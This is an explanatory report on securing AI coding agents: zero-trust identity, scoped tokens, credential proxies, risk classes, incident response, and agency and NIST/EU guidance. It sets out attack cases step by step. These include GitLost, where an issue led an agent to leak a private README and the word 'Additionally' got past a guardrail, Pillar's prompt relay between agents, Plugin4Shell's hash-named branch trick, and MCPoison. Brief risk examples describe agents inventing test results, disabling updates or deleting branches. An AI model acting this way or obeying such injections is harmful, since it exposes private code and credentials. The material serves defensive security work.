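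Secrets inside the sandbox are exposed to everything else inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything stored there, including Codex's own credentials. The container still protects the rest of the computer, but if a team copies a `.env` file full of passwords into it, those passwords can be stolen too unless the network rules leave no way to send them out.

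Limits on file access don't make the agent's permitted edits secure. Once someone exports the patch from the container, the new code will run on a developer's computer or in the build pipeline, with whatever access is available there. Checks on the finished change should therefore also run in a sandbox, at least until someone has reviewed the code.

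## Verifying identities, credentials and add-on components

The policy for issue 123 left the agent without a GitHub login, so a person had to check the fix and push it. A team that runs many agents will probably want them to push their own branches. A sandbox can't control what a request does once it reaches GitHub, so the team needs zero trust for that. The team also has to check what the agents bring in from outside, such as plugins and MCP servers.

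Two cases from 2026 show how much can depend on one missing restriction or check. In GitLost, an agent that answered issues in a public repository could also read the organisation's private ones. In Plugin4Shell, four coding agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but didn't check that they had received it.

### One push, from request to log entry

Suppose the search fix is ready and the developer tells the agent to "push this branch". With zero trust, the request might go like this:

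1. At the start of the session, the launcher gives the agent a certificate, a signed digital identity that other programs can verify. It records which developer started the session and for which issue.
2. The agent asks to push the branch `fix-123` to the repository `shop`. The request goes to a proxy outside the container, which acts as the policy enforcement point.
3. The proxy verifies the certificate and asks the policy decision point for a ruling. The decision point checks whether this developer may push to `shop`, whether agents may, and whether the branch and the changed files belong to the task.
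4. If every answer is yes, the decision point gets a token from GitHub that works only for `shop` and expires within an hour.
5. The proxy adds the token to the request and forwards it. GitHub checks the token and applies its own rules for the branch.
6. The proxy deletes the token and writes a log entry.

The entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:07:31Z",
  "developer": "dev-42",
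  "agent": "issue-agent/session-8841",
  "task": "issue 123",
  "action": "push shop fix-123",
  "policy": "agent-push version 12",
  "decision": "allow"
}
```

*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* (2026), an essay on agents in large companies, proposes much the same sequence. A control point outside the agent issues a short-lived grant for one operation, and a separate program checks the grant before carrying out the operation. One sample grant lets an agent run a repository's unit tests for the next five minutes. The essay also proposes recording why the system allowed an action, as well as what happened. The task and policy version in the log entry above serve that purpose.

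The proxy has to check the branch because a GitHub token can be limited to one repository but not to one branch. A token with permission to write code in a repository can write to every branch there that GitHub's branch rules don't protect. Changing the files that define GitHub's build workflows requires a separate permission, but a token without it can still alter a build script that those files run.

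### Separate identities and overlapping rights

If an agent pushes code with the developer's token, the log can't show which of them acted. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) calls this an "attribution gap" and notes that it also makes least privilege impossible, because a system can't give an agent narrower rights than its user if it can't tell them apart. A separate account for each team's agents is a good start, but a separate identity for each session is better because the team can then cut off one hijacked session without stopping the rest.

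A name in a request header doesn't prove which agent sent the request, because any program can send the same name. With a certificate, the agent's side has to prove that it holds a secret key. Companies still have to use general-purpose parts to build systems that authenticate agents this way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* refers to a proposed standard for authenticating agents, but describes it as a draft written by individuals and not adopted by the internet's main standards body.

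Once agents have their own identities, an agent's permissions should be the overlap of three sets: what the developer may do, what agents may do, and what the task needs.

| Action | Developer may | Agents may | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push `fix-123` to `shop` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read the private `billing` repository | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Merge into the main branch | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
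| Read the private `payroll` repository | No | Yes | No | Refuse |

Leaving out any one of the sets creates a gap. If the system didn't check the developer's rights, someone with no access to `payroll` could ask an agent to read it, which is the confused deputy problem again. If it checked only the developer's rights, it would allow the Azure DevOps attack, in which the agent could open both projects because the reviewer could. Checking the task is the hardest part to automate, because somebody has to translate "fix issue 123" into a list of actions.

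Many companies run agents that start automatically when someone opens or assigns an issue. Because no developer starts the agent, it is harder to say whose rights count. The safest choice is to use the rights of whoever wrote the text, since that person may be steering the agent. If the writer is a stranger who can't read any private repository, the overlap contains no private repositories. If the system instead uses the rights of the employee or script that assigned the issue, the overlap may contain all of them.

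When one agent delegates work to another, *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* recommends that the second agent receive a new, narrower grant of permissions for its subtask, with the original requester still on record. For example, a helper that a main agent asks to inspect failing tests needs to read two folders but has no reason to push changes.

### How long a token works, and what it opens

A 90-day token stays usable 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token (90 × 24 = 2,160). A thief who finds a token at a random moment in its life has, on average, half that life left to use it. That is 45 days for the 90-day token and 30 minutes for the one-hour token, so the ratio is the same.

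Scope matters as well. For a company with 200 repositories, multiplying repositories by hours gives a rough measure of exposure:

| Token | Repositories | Hours | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repository, one hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All repositories, one hour | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| One repository, 90 days | 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| All repositories, 90 days | 200 | 2,160 | 432,000 |

The product is misleading in the middle two rows. By this measure, an hour of access to all 200 repositories is less than a tenth as bad as 90 days of access to one. For code theft, the hour of access is usually far worse, because a script may need only minutes to copy them all, and the company can't get the copies back. The 90-day token exposes only one repository and its later changes.

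A token's lifetime matters more when the token has write access. An intruder with a 90-day token can wait for a holiday weekend, or come back after the team has cleaned up the first attack. A team should therefore limit scope first, particularly for read access, and then shorten the lifetime.

A short token lifetime mainly protects against misuse of leaked tokens, such as those exposed in a log or a forgotten file. It does little against a hijacked agent, which uses its token while it is valid and may be able to request another.

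Anthropic's guide sets short-lived tokens as a minimum. According to Pomerium, permanent API keys are no longer an acceptable starting point under the guide, even if a company replaces them on a schedule, because attackers can use models to search code for them.

### Credentials the agent never holds

In the push example, the token never enters the container, so the agent can't print it in an error message or paste it into a public comment, and a malicious package can't find it on disk. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* considers this stronger than giving an agent a short-lived credential. It describes a system that creates each secret when needed and inserts it directly into the connection.

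Hiding a credential doesn't stop the agent from using it. If the proxy added a GitHub token to every request to GitHub, a hijacked agent could read private code and delete branches without seeing the token. The proxy would then be a confused deputy itself. It has to check the action, the repository and the branch before adding the token.

The proxy also becomes a target, because it can obtain credentials for every agent it serves. It should run on a separate machine or under a separate account, where the agents' commands cannot reach it. It should be able to obtain only permissions that at least one agent needs.

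### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe an automated job in plain language, which a coding agent then carries out on GitHub's servers. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes how the security company Noma got such an agent to publish private code. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and posted a reply, and it had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

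The attack took four steps:

1. Noma opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer, and it included a question about the README file of a private repository.
2. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent.
3. The agent fetched the README from the public repository and from the private one.
4. It posted both in a public comment.

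The attacker needed only a GitHub account. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but Levi kept varying the text and found that the word "Additionally" led the model to rephrase its answer instead of refusing.

Limiting the token's read access to the public repository would have prevented the leak. The agent might still have followed the instruction, but GitHub would have refused to send it the private file. A shorter token lifetime would have made no difference, since the agent needed the token for only one run. A credential proxy would have helped only if it had blocked requests for other repositories. Removing the agent's ability to comment would also have stopped the leak, but the agent's job was to reply to issues.

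The token that GitHub Actions creates automatically for each job can't open the organisation's other private repositories. Someone has to supply a broader credential to allow the kind of access Noma used, so the safe setting was the default. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* describes GitLost as a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. It adds that GitHub's security guidance already recommended least privilege.

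The Next Web's *'GitLost'* puts more of the blame on GitHub. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, and as of July GitHub had not added one. The Next Web also reports that the flaw has no code fix. That is a fair description of the prompt injection, but changing the workflow's permissions is a simple way to fix the leak.

BeyondMachines (2025) recommended the same remedy after the 2025 demonstration with GitHub's MCP server, advising developers to limit an assistant's access to only the repositories it needs. Teams grant broader access partly because private repositories have long been open to many employees without much harm. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), argues that this worked only while every reader was a human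 employee. Once an agent that reads public issues also has access, Malhotra considers everything in those repositories "one well-crafted issue away from public".

The GitLost demonstration exposed one file, a README. In *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, Cross (2026) wrote in September that there were no confirmed reports of GitLost being used in a real attack.

### Agents in build pipelines

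An agent in a build pipeline usually runs unsupervised. Outsiders can often start it by opening an issue or a pull request, and the pipeline may hold the keys for publishing the product. Such agents are likely to become more common. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), GitHub made Agentic Workflows available to every repository on its site on 28 October.

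The problem extends beyond GitHub's product. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes flaws in pipelines that used Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. With Claude Code, prompt injection let researchers run their own commands and steal credentials. Google gave the Gemini CLI flaw the maximum severity score and changed what the agent trusts when it runs without a user. All three vendors released mitigations, but organisations with similar default settings may still be exposed.

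Splitting the work between agents with different rights isn't a complete defence either. Hyrax (2026) describes an attack on Google's `adk-python` repository, which had one set of agents for outside contributors and a more powerful set for maintainers. Outsiders couldn't contact the powerful agents directly, but the security company Pillar showed that hidden instructions in a pull request could make a weak agent pass a prompt to a powerful one. The attack exposed a GitHub token and a key for Google's cloud. Google has fixed the flaw.

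It is safer to let the agent only read, and to give the writing to an ordinary script with no model in it. This fragment of a GitHub Actions workflow sets the permissions of each job:

```yaml
permissions: {}        # no access unless a job lists it
jobs:
  answer-issue:        # the agent runs here
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
  post-comment:        # a fixed script, no model
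    needs: answer-issue
    permissions:
      issues: write
```

The agent drafts a reply. The script checks its length, removes links and images, and posts it on the issue that started the run. A hijacked agent can still write a rude or misleading reply, but it can't push code, and without access to private repositories it has no private code to reveal. The keys for publishing the product belong in a different workflow, which starts only after a person merges a change.

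InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes a similar split in Agentic Workflows, where agents can only read by default and separate jobs do the writing. These protections don't apply if a team gives the agent direct write permission or adds its own jobs. The split alone wouldn't have stopped GitLost, because the workflow was supposed to post a public comment.

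### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents can install plugins, which add tools, instructions and MCP servers. A malicious plugin doesn't have to break into anything, because it runs with the agent's access. Companies therefore review plugins before allowing them and pin each one to the version they reviewed. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character string that Git calculates from the contents of that version. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's Copilot documentation describes a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

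In September 2026 AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four agents broke this promise. AIR, a company that sells security for agent add-ons, tested Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. In the first three, the attack works like this:

1. A company reviews a plugin and pins it to a commit hash.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch and names it after that hash.
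3. The attacker puts malicious code in the branch and makes it the repository's default, so that a fresh download includes it.
4. The agent downloads the repository and asks Git for the hash. Git finds a branch with that name and selects it instead of the commit.
5. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports the pinned version.

Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then asked Git for it under the temporary name `FETCH_HEAD`, so an attacker could get the same result with a default branch of that name. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, notes that a one-line check fixes the flaw:

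```bash
# What the agents did: request the pinned version
git checkout "$PIN"

# What was missing: stop if a different version arrived
[ "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PIN" ] || exit 1
```

The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, through a stolen account, a dishonest author or a change of owner. Gaining that control is difficult but not rare. In earlier research, AIR described hijackings of 925 agent skills, a kind of add-on, that affected 134,000 agents. Pinning is supposed to protect users when this happens by keeping them on the code they reviewed.

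AIR's own analysis suggests that fewer agents were easy to attack than the millions described as affected in its headline. A marketplace can block the branch-name version of the attack by accepting only plugins from hosts that refuse branches named like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. Plugins hosted there would have been safe from that version, but not from the one that worked on Gemini CLI. AIR sells an add-on marketplace that it says was not affected, but the missing check is easy to confirm, and two of the vendors have added it.

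AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Response | What the vendor published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, in June | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified in August | A changelog entry on verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | No changelog entry that Digital Matters could find |
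| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

Because of Anthropic's silence, a company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly. By 18 September none of the four vendors had issued a security advisory, and the flaw had no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a scanner that relies on that catalogue wouldn't have reported it.

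A company can update its agents, keep a list of the repositories its pins refer to, and control who may add new sources. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that in November GitHub gave administrators a setting that requires skills, hooks and MCP servers for Copilot to come through plugins. This leaves fewer sources to review but makes the company more dependent on plugin pins. Before turning on the setting, administrators should check whether their version of Copilot now verifies those pins.

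Even a working pin proves only that the code hasn't changed since the review, so any malicious code the reviewer missed will still be there.

### MCP servers that change after approval

MCP servers pose a similar problem, because a developer usually approves a server once and the agent then uses it for months. Canyon Road, a vendor that catalogues flaws in AI tools, lists a case from August 2025 called MCPoison. After a developer had approved a project's MCP configuration, an attacker could change it to run a command every time the developer opened the project. The tool tied the approval to the configuration entry and did not require new approval when the entry's contents changed.

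For a server that runs on the developer's machine, the team can pin the program's version and checksum and require new approval whenever the configuration changes. Canyon Road recommends pinning and change detection.

A remote server is harder to pin because its operator can replace the code at any time. The client can still calculate a fingerprint of what the server offers, including each tool's name, description and parameters, and block the server if the fingerprint changes. This detects a hostile instruction added to a tool's description, but not a code change that leaves the description as it was and copies the data the tool receives.

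Fingerprints also don't verify what a tool returns. The Sentry server in the agentjacking attack was genuine and unchanged, but its error reports contained text from strangers. An MCP server therefore needs the same limits as the agent, with a credential for one project and no access to the developer's other keys.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In May 2026 Anthropic published a guide that arranges these and many other measures in three tiers. The announcement, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, as does Varonis, a security company. Pomerium and the Identity Defined Security Alliance call them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. The second set is almost certainly the guide's own, because Pomerium quotes a sentence from the guide in which Advanced eventually becomes the Enterprise standard and Enterprise becomes Foundation. The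 difference can cause confusion because "Advanced" is the middle tier in the announcement and the top tier in the guide.

These are some of the measures in Pomerium's summary:

| Area | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity, short-lived tokens | Managed certificates that both sides of a connection check | Identity tied to a security chip |
| Access | Fixed roles, refusal by default | Rules that consider context, temporary extra rights | A new check at every action, rights that end with the job |
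| Isolation | Each service accepts only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that protects data even while a program uses it |
| Records | Logs with request numbers | Logs that nobody can alter | A full history that the team can replay |

Pomerium describes Foundation as sufficient only for small teams and Enterprise as the right goal for most organisations. The tiers are more useful as a checklist than as a grade, because a team can reach the top tier in one row with fairly little work and remain at the bottom in another. For example, the design for "push this branch" checks every action, which belongs to the top tier, but its log is an ordinary file that an administrator could edit.

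The guide includes a useful test of whether a measure makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Tedium does not deter an agent, which can repeat a step thousands of times. Limiting a token to one repository passes the test, because no wording in an issue can make GitHub accept the token elsewhere. GitHub's guardrail in GitLost failed the test. A one-hour token lifetime falls in between, since it makes an old stolen token useless but still lets a thief with a fresh one use it within the hour.

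*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* (2026), a critical review of the guide, also calls this test the guide's most useful idea, but argues that friction may still have some value. Attackers pay for their models too, so a tedious attack may become too expensive. The review describes the technical advice as competent and parts of the history of zero trust as wrong. Its main objection is that the guide names no authors and cites no sources.

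Large companies may find even the first tier difficult. Resilient Cyber points out that many have hundreds of business units and several incompatible identity systems, and are still trying to apply zero trust to their human users.

### Misuse of valid permissions

An agent with a verified identity can still do damage with its legitimate permissions. Anthropic concedes this in its announcement, and *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* bases its main objection on it. Authentication proves which agent is acting, and a sandbox limits where it acts, but neither shows whether an action is part of the current task. In GitLost, even a perfect certificate would have proved only that GitHub's own agent was reading the private file.

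The guide addresses this with "least agency", which Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* defines as granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. Least privilege already requires something similar for access, but least agency also covers what the agent may do with its access, how often, and how much it may do without a person. For instance, ForkLog mentions limits on how often the agent makes calls, and *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* includes how closely a human watches. The review regards least agency as an extension of least privilege, which seems right.

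In the push example, the agent has write access to `shop` under least privilege. Under least agency, it can push only `fix-123`, can change only the search function and its tests, and needs a person's approval to push a second time. These limits would stop a hijacked agent from overwriting other branches, changing a build script or flooding the pipeline with hundreds of builds.

The agent could still push a search function that lacks an access check, because doing so would break no rule. Least agency therefore only partly answers the objection, and tests and reviews before the merge have to catch flaws like this one.

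PORTICO's experiments showed that tighter limits also block legitimate work. Least agency therefore needs a quick way to request more access, or developers will go back to broad tokens.

### Evidence that these measures reduce incidents

The case for narrow credentials rests mainly on how they work. If a token doesn't grant access to a repository, an agent that uses only that token can't leak the repository's private code, however well an attacker words a malicious issue. This reasoning is about as reliable as security advice gets, but it applies to one attack path at a time and doesn't show how many incidents a company would avoid.

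The experiments with PORTICO and Dhuri's gate add some support, since both controls blocked the forbidden actions they were built to stop. But the researchers designed the situations to encourage the agent to attempt those actions, so the results don't show how often a company would need the controls.

Anthropic's guide can't fill that gap because it cites no studies. A useful comparison would follow similar teams over the same period, some with organisation-wide tokens and some with tokens for single repositories, and count leaks and unauthorised changes per thousand agent sessions. It would need many sessions, because confirmed incidents of any one type may be rare. If nobody used GitLost in a real attack, fixing that vulnerability everywhere wouldn't have reduced the number of incidents.

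## Setting an organisation's policy and measuring whether it works

A company that runs hundreds of agent sessions a day can't set up a separate sandbox policy, token and review plan for each one. It can instead sort tasks into a few classes by the damage they could do and set the limits for each class in advance. Six government agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, while Anthropic argues for wider use within limits. No published field study appears to have compared similar teams with and without these guardrails, so a company has to measure its own results, though simple percentages can be misleading.

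### Three classes of task

The company in the running example could start with this policy:

| | Minor | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely damage | A few hours of lost work | A flaw that reaches customers, or a leak of private code | Loss of customer data or money, or an outage that nobody can quickly undo |
| Examples | Documentation, an internal test tool | Issue 123, a new report page | Login, payments, build scripts, rules files, production data |
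| Autonomy | The agent works alone and opens a pull request | A person approves the plan, then the agent works alone in the sandbox | The agent suggests changes, and a person carries out every step outside the sandbox |
| Access | A disposable copy of one repository, no secrets | The same, plus a test database with invented customers | The same as for serious tasks, and never production keys |
| Review before merging | Automatic checks, and a person reads one change in ten | Automatic checks, and a person reads the whole change | Automatic checks, two human reviewers, and security tests written by a person |
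| Owner | The team lead | The head of the product | An executive who can stop a release |
| Storage time for logs | 90 days | One year | Three years |

The sampling rate and storage times are only starting values, which the company should adjust once it has results of its own.

A task's class depends on how much damage a mistake could do, however easy the task looks. The fix for issue 123 may be a single line, but a mistake in it could show one customer's orders to another. Rules files look like documentation but belong in the severe class because they affect every later session.

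A task can also change class partway through. If the search fix requires changing the access check `orders_visible_to`, the task becomes severe. The pipeline can detect this from the path of the changed file and require a second reviewer. The agent shouldn't decide this itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval, and want controls to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work.

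The policy should list each owner by name and job title. The owner accepts the remaining risks, approves exceptions and can switch the agents off. Responsibility is fairly clear when a developer is at the keyboard, or when an agent has its own narrow account for one job. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, sees problems between these two cases, where an agent uses a person's access rights in systems that the person isn't watching.

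Exceptions need an owner too, and an end date:

```yaml
exception: contact registry.npmjs.org
task: issue 140, replace the date library
reason: package missing from the company's package server
approved_by: R. Haddad
expires: 2026-12-11
```

The last line keeps the exception from becoming the policy unnoticed. If developers request the same exception every week, the rule is probably wrong, and in this example the company should add the package to its own server.

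The logs have to record what the agent did, on whose authority, and what the gates blocked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete log entries. They also warn that agents' logs are large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find the entries that matter. Logging also raises privacy problems, because prompts can contain passwords or customers' details. Anthropic's Cowork agent includes prompt text in the activity data it exports, while Claude Code includes it only if the company turns that option on. Before the export starts, the company should decide who may read this text.

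### Responding to an incident

An incident plan for agents has to work in minutes, because an agent with an insider's access can do its damage in one session. Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, according to a 2026 Ponemon Institute report cited by Anthropic.

Suppose a gate reports that a session working on issue 123 tried to upload a file to an unknown address. The company could respond like this:

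1. Suspend the session's identity, cancel its tokens and stop the container without deleting it.
2. Save the logs, the full prompt and the container's files.
3. List everything the session read, changed or contacted, and replace any key it could have read.
4. Hold its pull requests, and re-examine earlier changes by sessions that read the same issue.
5. Find the text or mistake that caused the attempt, close the path, and repeat the attempt to confirm that it now fails.
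6. Inform the owner, anyone affected and, where the law requires it, the authorities.

The second step conflicts with the sandbox policy for issue 123, under which a script deletes the container and the copy when the session ends. The script should keep both whenever a gate has blocked something.

The company also needs a way to stop more than one session. Anthropic recommends planning three levels: disabling the write operations of one integration, removing access for one group of users, and switching off connections for the whole organisation.

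Official advice on such incidents is new. In 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but note that they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

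NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" more narrowly than a coding team needs. The term covers significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. An agent that deletes remote branches after misreading a request would count. An upload caused by a hidden comment would not, because an attacker instructed it, although it may be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A team needs one plan for both, since it won't know in the first minutes which kind it is facing. The agencies also define near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have led to an incident. If a gate blocks a deletion, that is a near-miss, and recording it shows which limits the company depends on.

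### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five countries, is advice, with no legal force of its own. It sorts the risks into five groups:

| Risk group | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A token for every repository when the task needs one |
| Design and configuration | A permission check at start-up and none afterwards |
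| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a server running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | One agent invents a test result, and a second agent merges the change because of it |
| Accountability | Several agents contributed to a faulty change, and nobody can reconstruct which decision caused it |

The policy table mostly covers privilege and accountability. A company that lets agents work together also needs a rule for structural risk, such as requiring that an agent's approval never replace a person's.

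The agencies recommend that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They argue that more autonomy magnifies every design flaw and gap in oversight, and that nobody can yet test agents reliably. Evaluation results can change with small differences in wording, and many failures come from interactions between components that each work properly alone. Until testing improves, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to value reversibility above efficiency. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

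Read strictly, this would rule out issue 123, because the search handles customers' orders. But the agencies don't set a threshold for "low-risk", and a task's rating can depend on whether the company assesses it before or after applying the guardrails. The repair is dangerous with full access to a laptop, but much less can go wrong in a container with made-up customer data and a human reviewer.

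The guidance also gives advice on high-stakes actions, such as requiring human approval and issuing credentials only when the agent needs them. That advice would have little purpose if agents never took part in such work. CISA's notice announcing the guidance (2026) lists limits on access and autonomy among the recommendations but omits the restriction to low-risk tasks. A reasonable reading is that agents shouldn't do risky work on their own.

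### The case for wider use with bounded risk

In Anthropic's guide for security chiefs, Clinton argues that when security chiefs refuse to allow agents, employees connect them anyway, leaving the company with no logs and no way to switch the agents off. Approving everything, however, leads to incidents. Clinton therefore wants security chiefs to work out how much damage an agent could do, limit it, and deliberately accept the remaining risk.

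Clinton's team asks four questions about each proposed use: what untrusted content the agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether the company can see its actions. The team asks these questions to find conditions under which it would approve the use. For issue 123, the agent would read strangers' comments, and it could make edits and run commands under the session's own identity. The damage would be limited to a disposable copy and any harmful changes that passed review, and the company could see the agent's actions in a log of every request.

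The guide's main example is an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers with production failures. At first it could only read production logs, write Slack messages and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced its model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any engineer arrived. It then asked another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

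Clinton takes this as evidence that the controls worked, since the new behaviour happened in a visible channel and the code still needed human review. The example also supports the agencies' caution, because the agent became able to get code written by sending messages even though its permissions hadn't changed. A company that had classed the agent as minor would have had to move it up a class after a routine model update. So the policy should require a new assessment when the model changes, as well as when the tools or tokens do.

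Anthropic rated the agent's exposure to untrusted content as "none" because the logs and messages were the company's own. This answer also looks too optimistic, since production logs often record text that outsiders typed, such as web addresses and form entries. The Sentry attack used this kind of path.

Anthropic recommends wider use of agents that it sells. Clinton gives no figures for how often bans lead employees to use agents secretly, or for incident rates at companies that follow the four questions. The strongest evidence in the guide is that, by July 2026, an internal agent wrote more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic. The company says it can do this safely mainly because it uses temporary virtual machines without production keys and has humans review every change. Its experience shows that wide use is practical at a company with unusual expertise, but not how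 many flaws got past these safeguards.

The two sides agree on narrow access, gradual rollout, monitoring and human responsibility. In coding, a person can also still easily reject the agent's work at the merge, so there is a good case for allowing the serious class. The agencies' caution is more convincing for production data, where an agent's mistake takes effect at once and may be permanent.

### NIST's framework and its AI profile

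NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) covers the whole development process in four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. It describes outcomes and leaves the methods to each company, and NIST doesn't intend it as a checklist. The framework is voluntary for companies outside government, although a customer can require it by contract.

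In the draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) propose two new practices. One is a plan for continuously improving security processes, and the other concerns reliable software updates. NIST had planned to finish this version by 31 March, but version 1.1, from February 2022, was still the final version when NIST updated its project page in April 2026.

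*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the framework's AI profile by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, adds practices for developing AI models. The profile, final since July 2024, is mainly useful to a company that trains its own coding model. A company whose agent repairs an order search will find most of what it needs in the main framework, which applies to any software.

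Two other NIST projects may become more useful. The *Cyber SI Profile*, originally the Cyber AI Profile, is still a draft, but will cover the security of AI systems and their use in attack and defence. *New Live Guidelines for Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations Practices* shows how to apply the SSDF in working build pipelines, starting with one based on Microsoft Azure.

Some in the industry want bigger changes. In *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI*, Villa argues that the framework assumes that developers can learn secure coding, that changes are small enough for people to review, and that tools give the same result each time. Villa wants code review and testing to be mandatory when AI writes the code, with at least one check that doesn't use a language model. In a survey by Sonar, Villa's employer, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-written code,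 but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

Sonar sells such checks, so its proposal would create demand for its product. People don't write the same code twice either, and review and testing exist because people make mistakes. Villa's point about volume is stronger. Sonar associates agents with three to five times as many added lines per project, and a review process that depends on careful reading needs more reviewers or smaller changes to handle that.

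### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a law that makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the software and connected devices they sell in the EU, whether a developer or an agent wrote the code. In the example, customers install the company's software, so the Act would apply if the company sells it in the EU, even if the source code is public.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the product's risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings, list its components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. They must also take due care with third-party components, so a package that an agent adds on its own initiative gives the manufacturer legal work as well as technical risk. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or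 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has to send a first warning within 24 hours. The same deadline applies to severe incidents, including those that could put malicious code into the product. If a hijacked agent planted a back door in the order search, the company might have to report this even if nobody had used it yet. The company would find it very hard to meet the deadline without logs that link each change to an agent session.

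Following NIST's framework would produce much of the evidence the Act requires, but wouldn't by itself prove compliance. Villa wants NIST to align the two so that companies don't have to do similar work twice.

### What to measure

Four measures together give a fair picture of whether the policy works:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flaws | Security flaws that a person or a successful attack has verified, per change and in total | The rate can fall while the total rises |
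| Escaped flaws | Confirmed flaws that someone finds after the merge, within the same number of days for every change | Without a fixed period, recent changes look too good |
| Blocked actions | Requests that a gate refused, sorted into harmful, harmless and unclear | A gate that blocks nothing may be switched off |
| Time lost | Hours spent on approvals, false alarms and failed tasks | Developers' own estimates can be far off |

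Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and 30 of them (30%) contain a flaw. A year later, it uses agents with guardrails and makes 300 changes a month, and 60 of them (20%) contain a flaw. The rate has fallen by a third, but the number of flawed changes has doubled. If the team's checks catch three quarters of the flawed changes in both years, the number they miss rises from an average of 7.5 a month to 15. The team would have to lower the rate to 10% to get back to 30 flawed changes a month.

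The rate shows whether a typical change has become safer, while the total is closer to what an attacker cares about. The company should report both, along with the size of the changes, because an agent that combines three repairs in one pull request will have a higher rate than one that submits them separately.

Blocked actions are harder to interpret. Fifty blocks in a week could come from an attack or from a rule that stops the test tool from saving its cache, so someone has to examine at least a sample. The company can also send a harmless but forbidden request through each gate every day. If a gate doesn't block and log that request, its low count isn't evidence that few forbidden actions were attempted.

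The company should use recorded times where it can to measure how much a guardrail slows people down. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Those tools are now out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason not to rely on a survey.

### A trial, worked through

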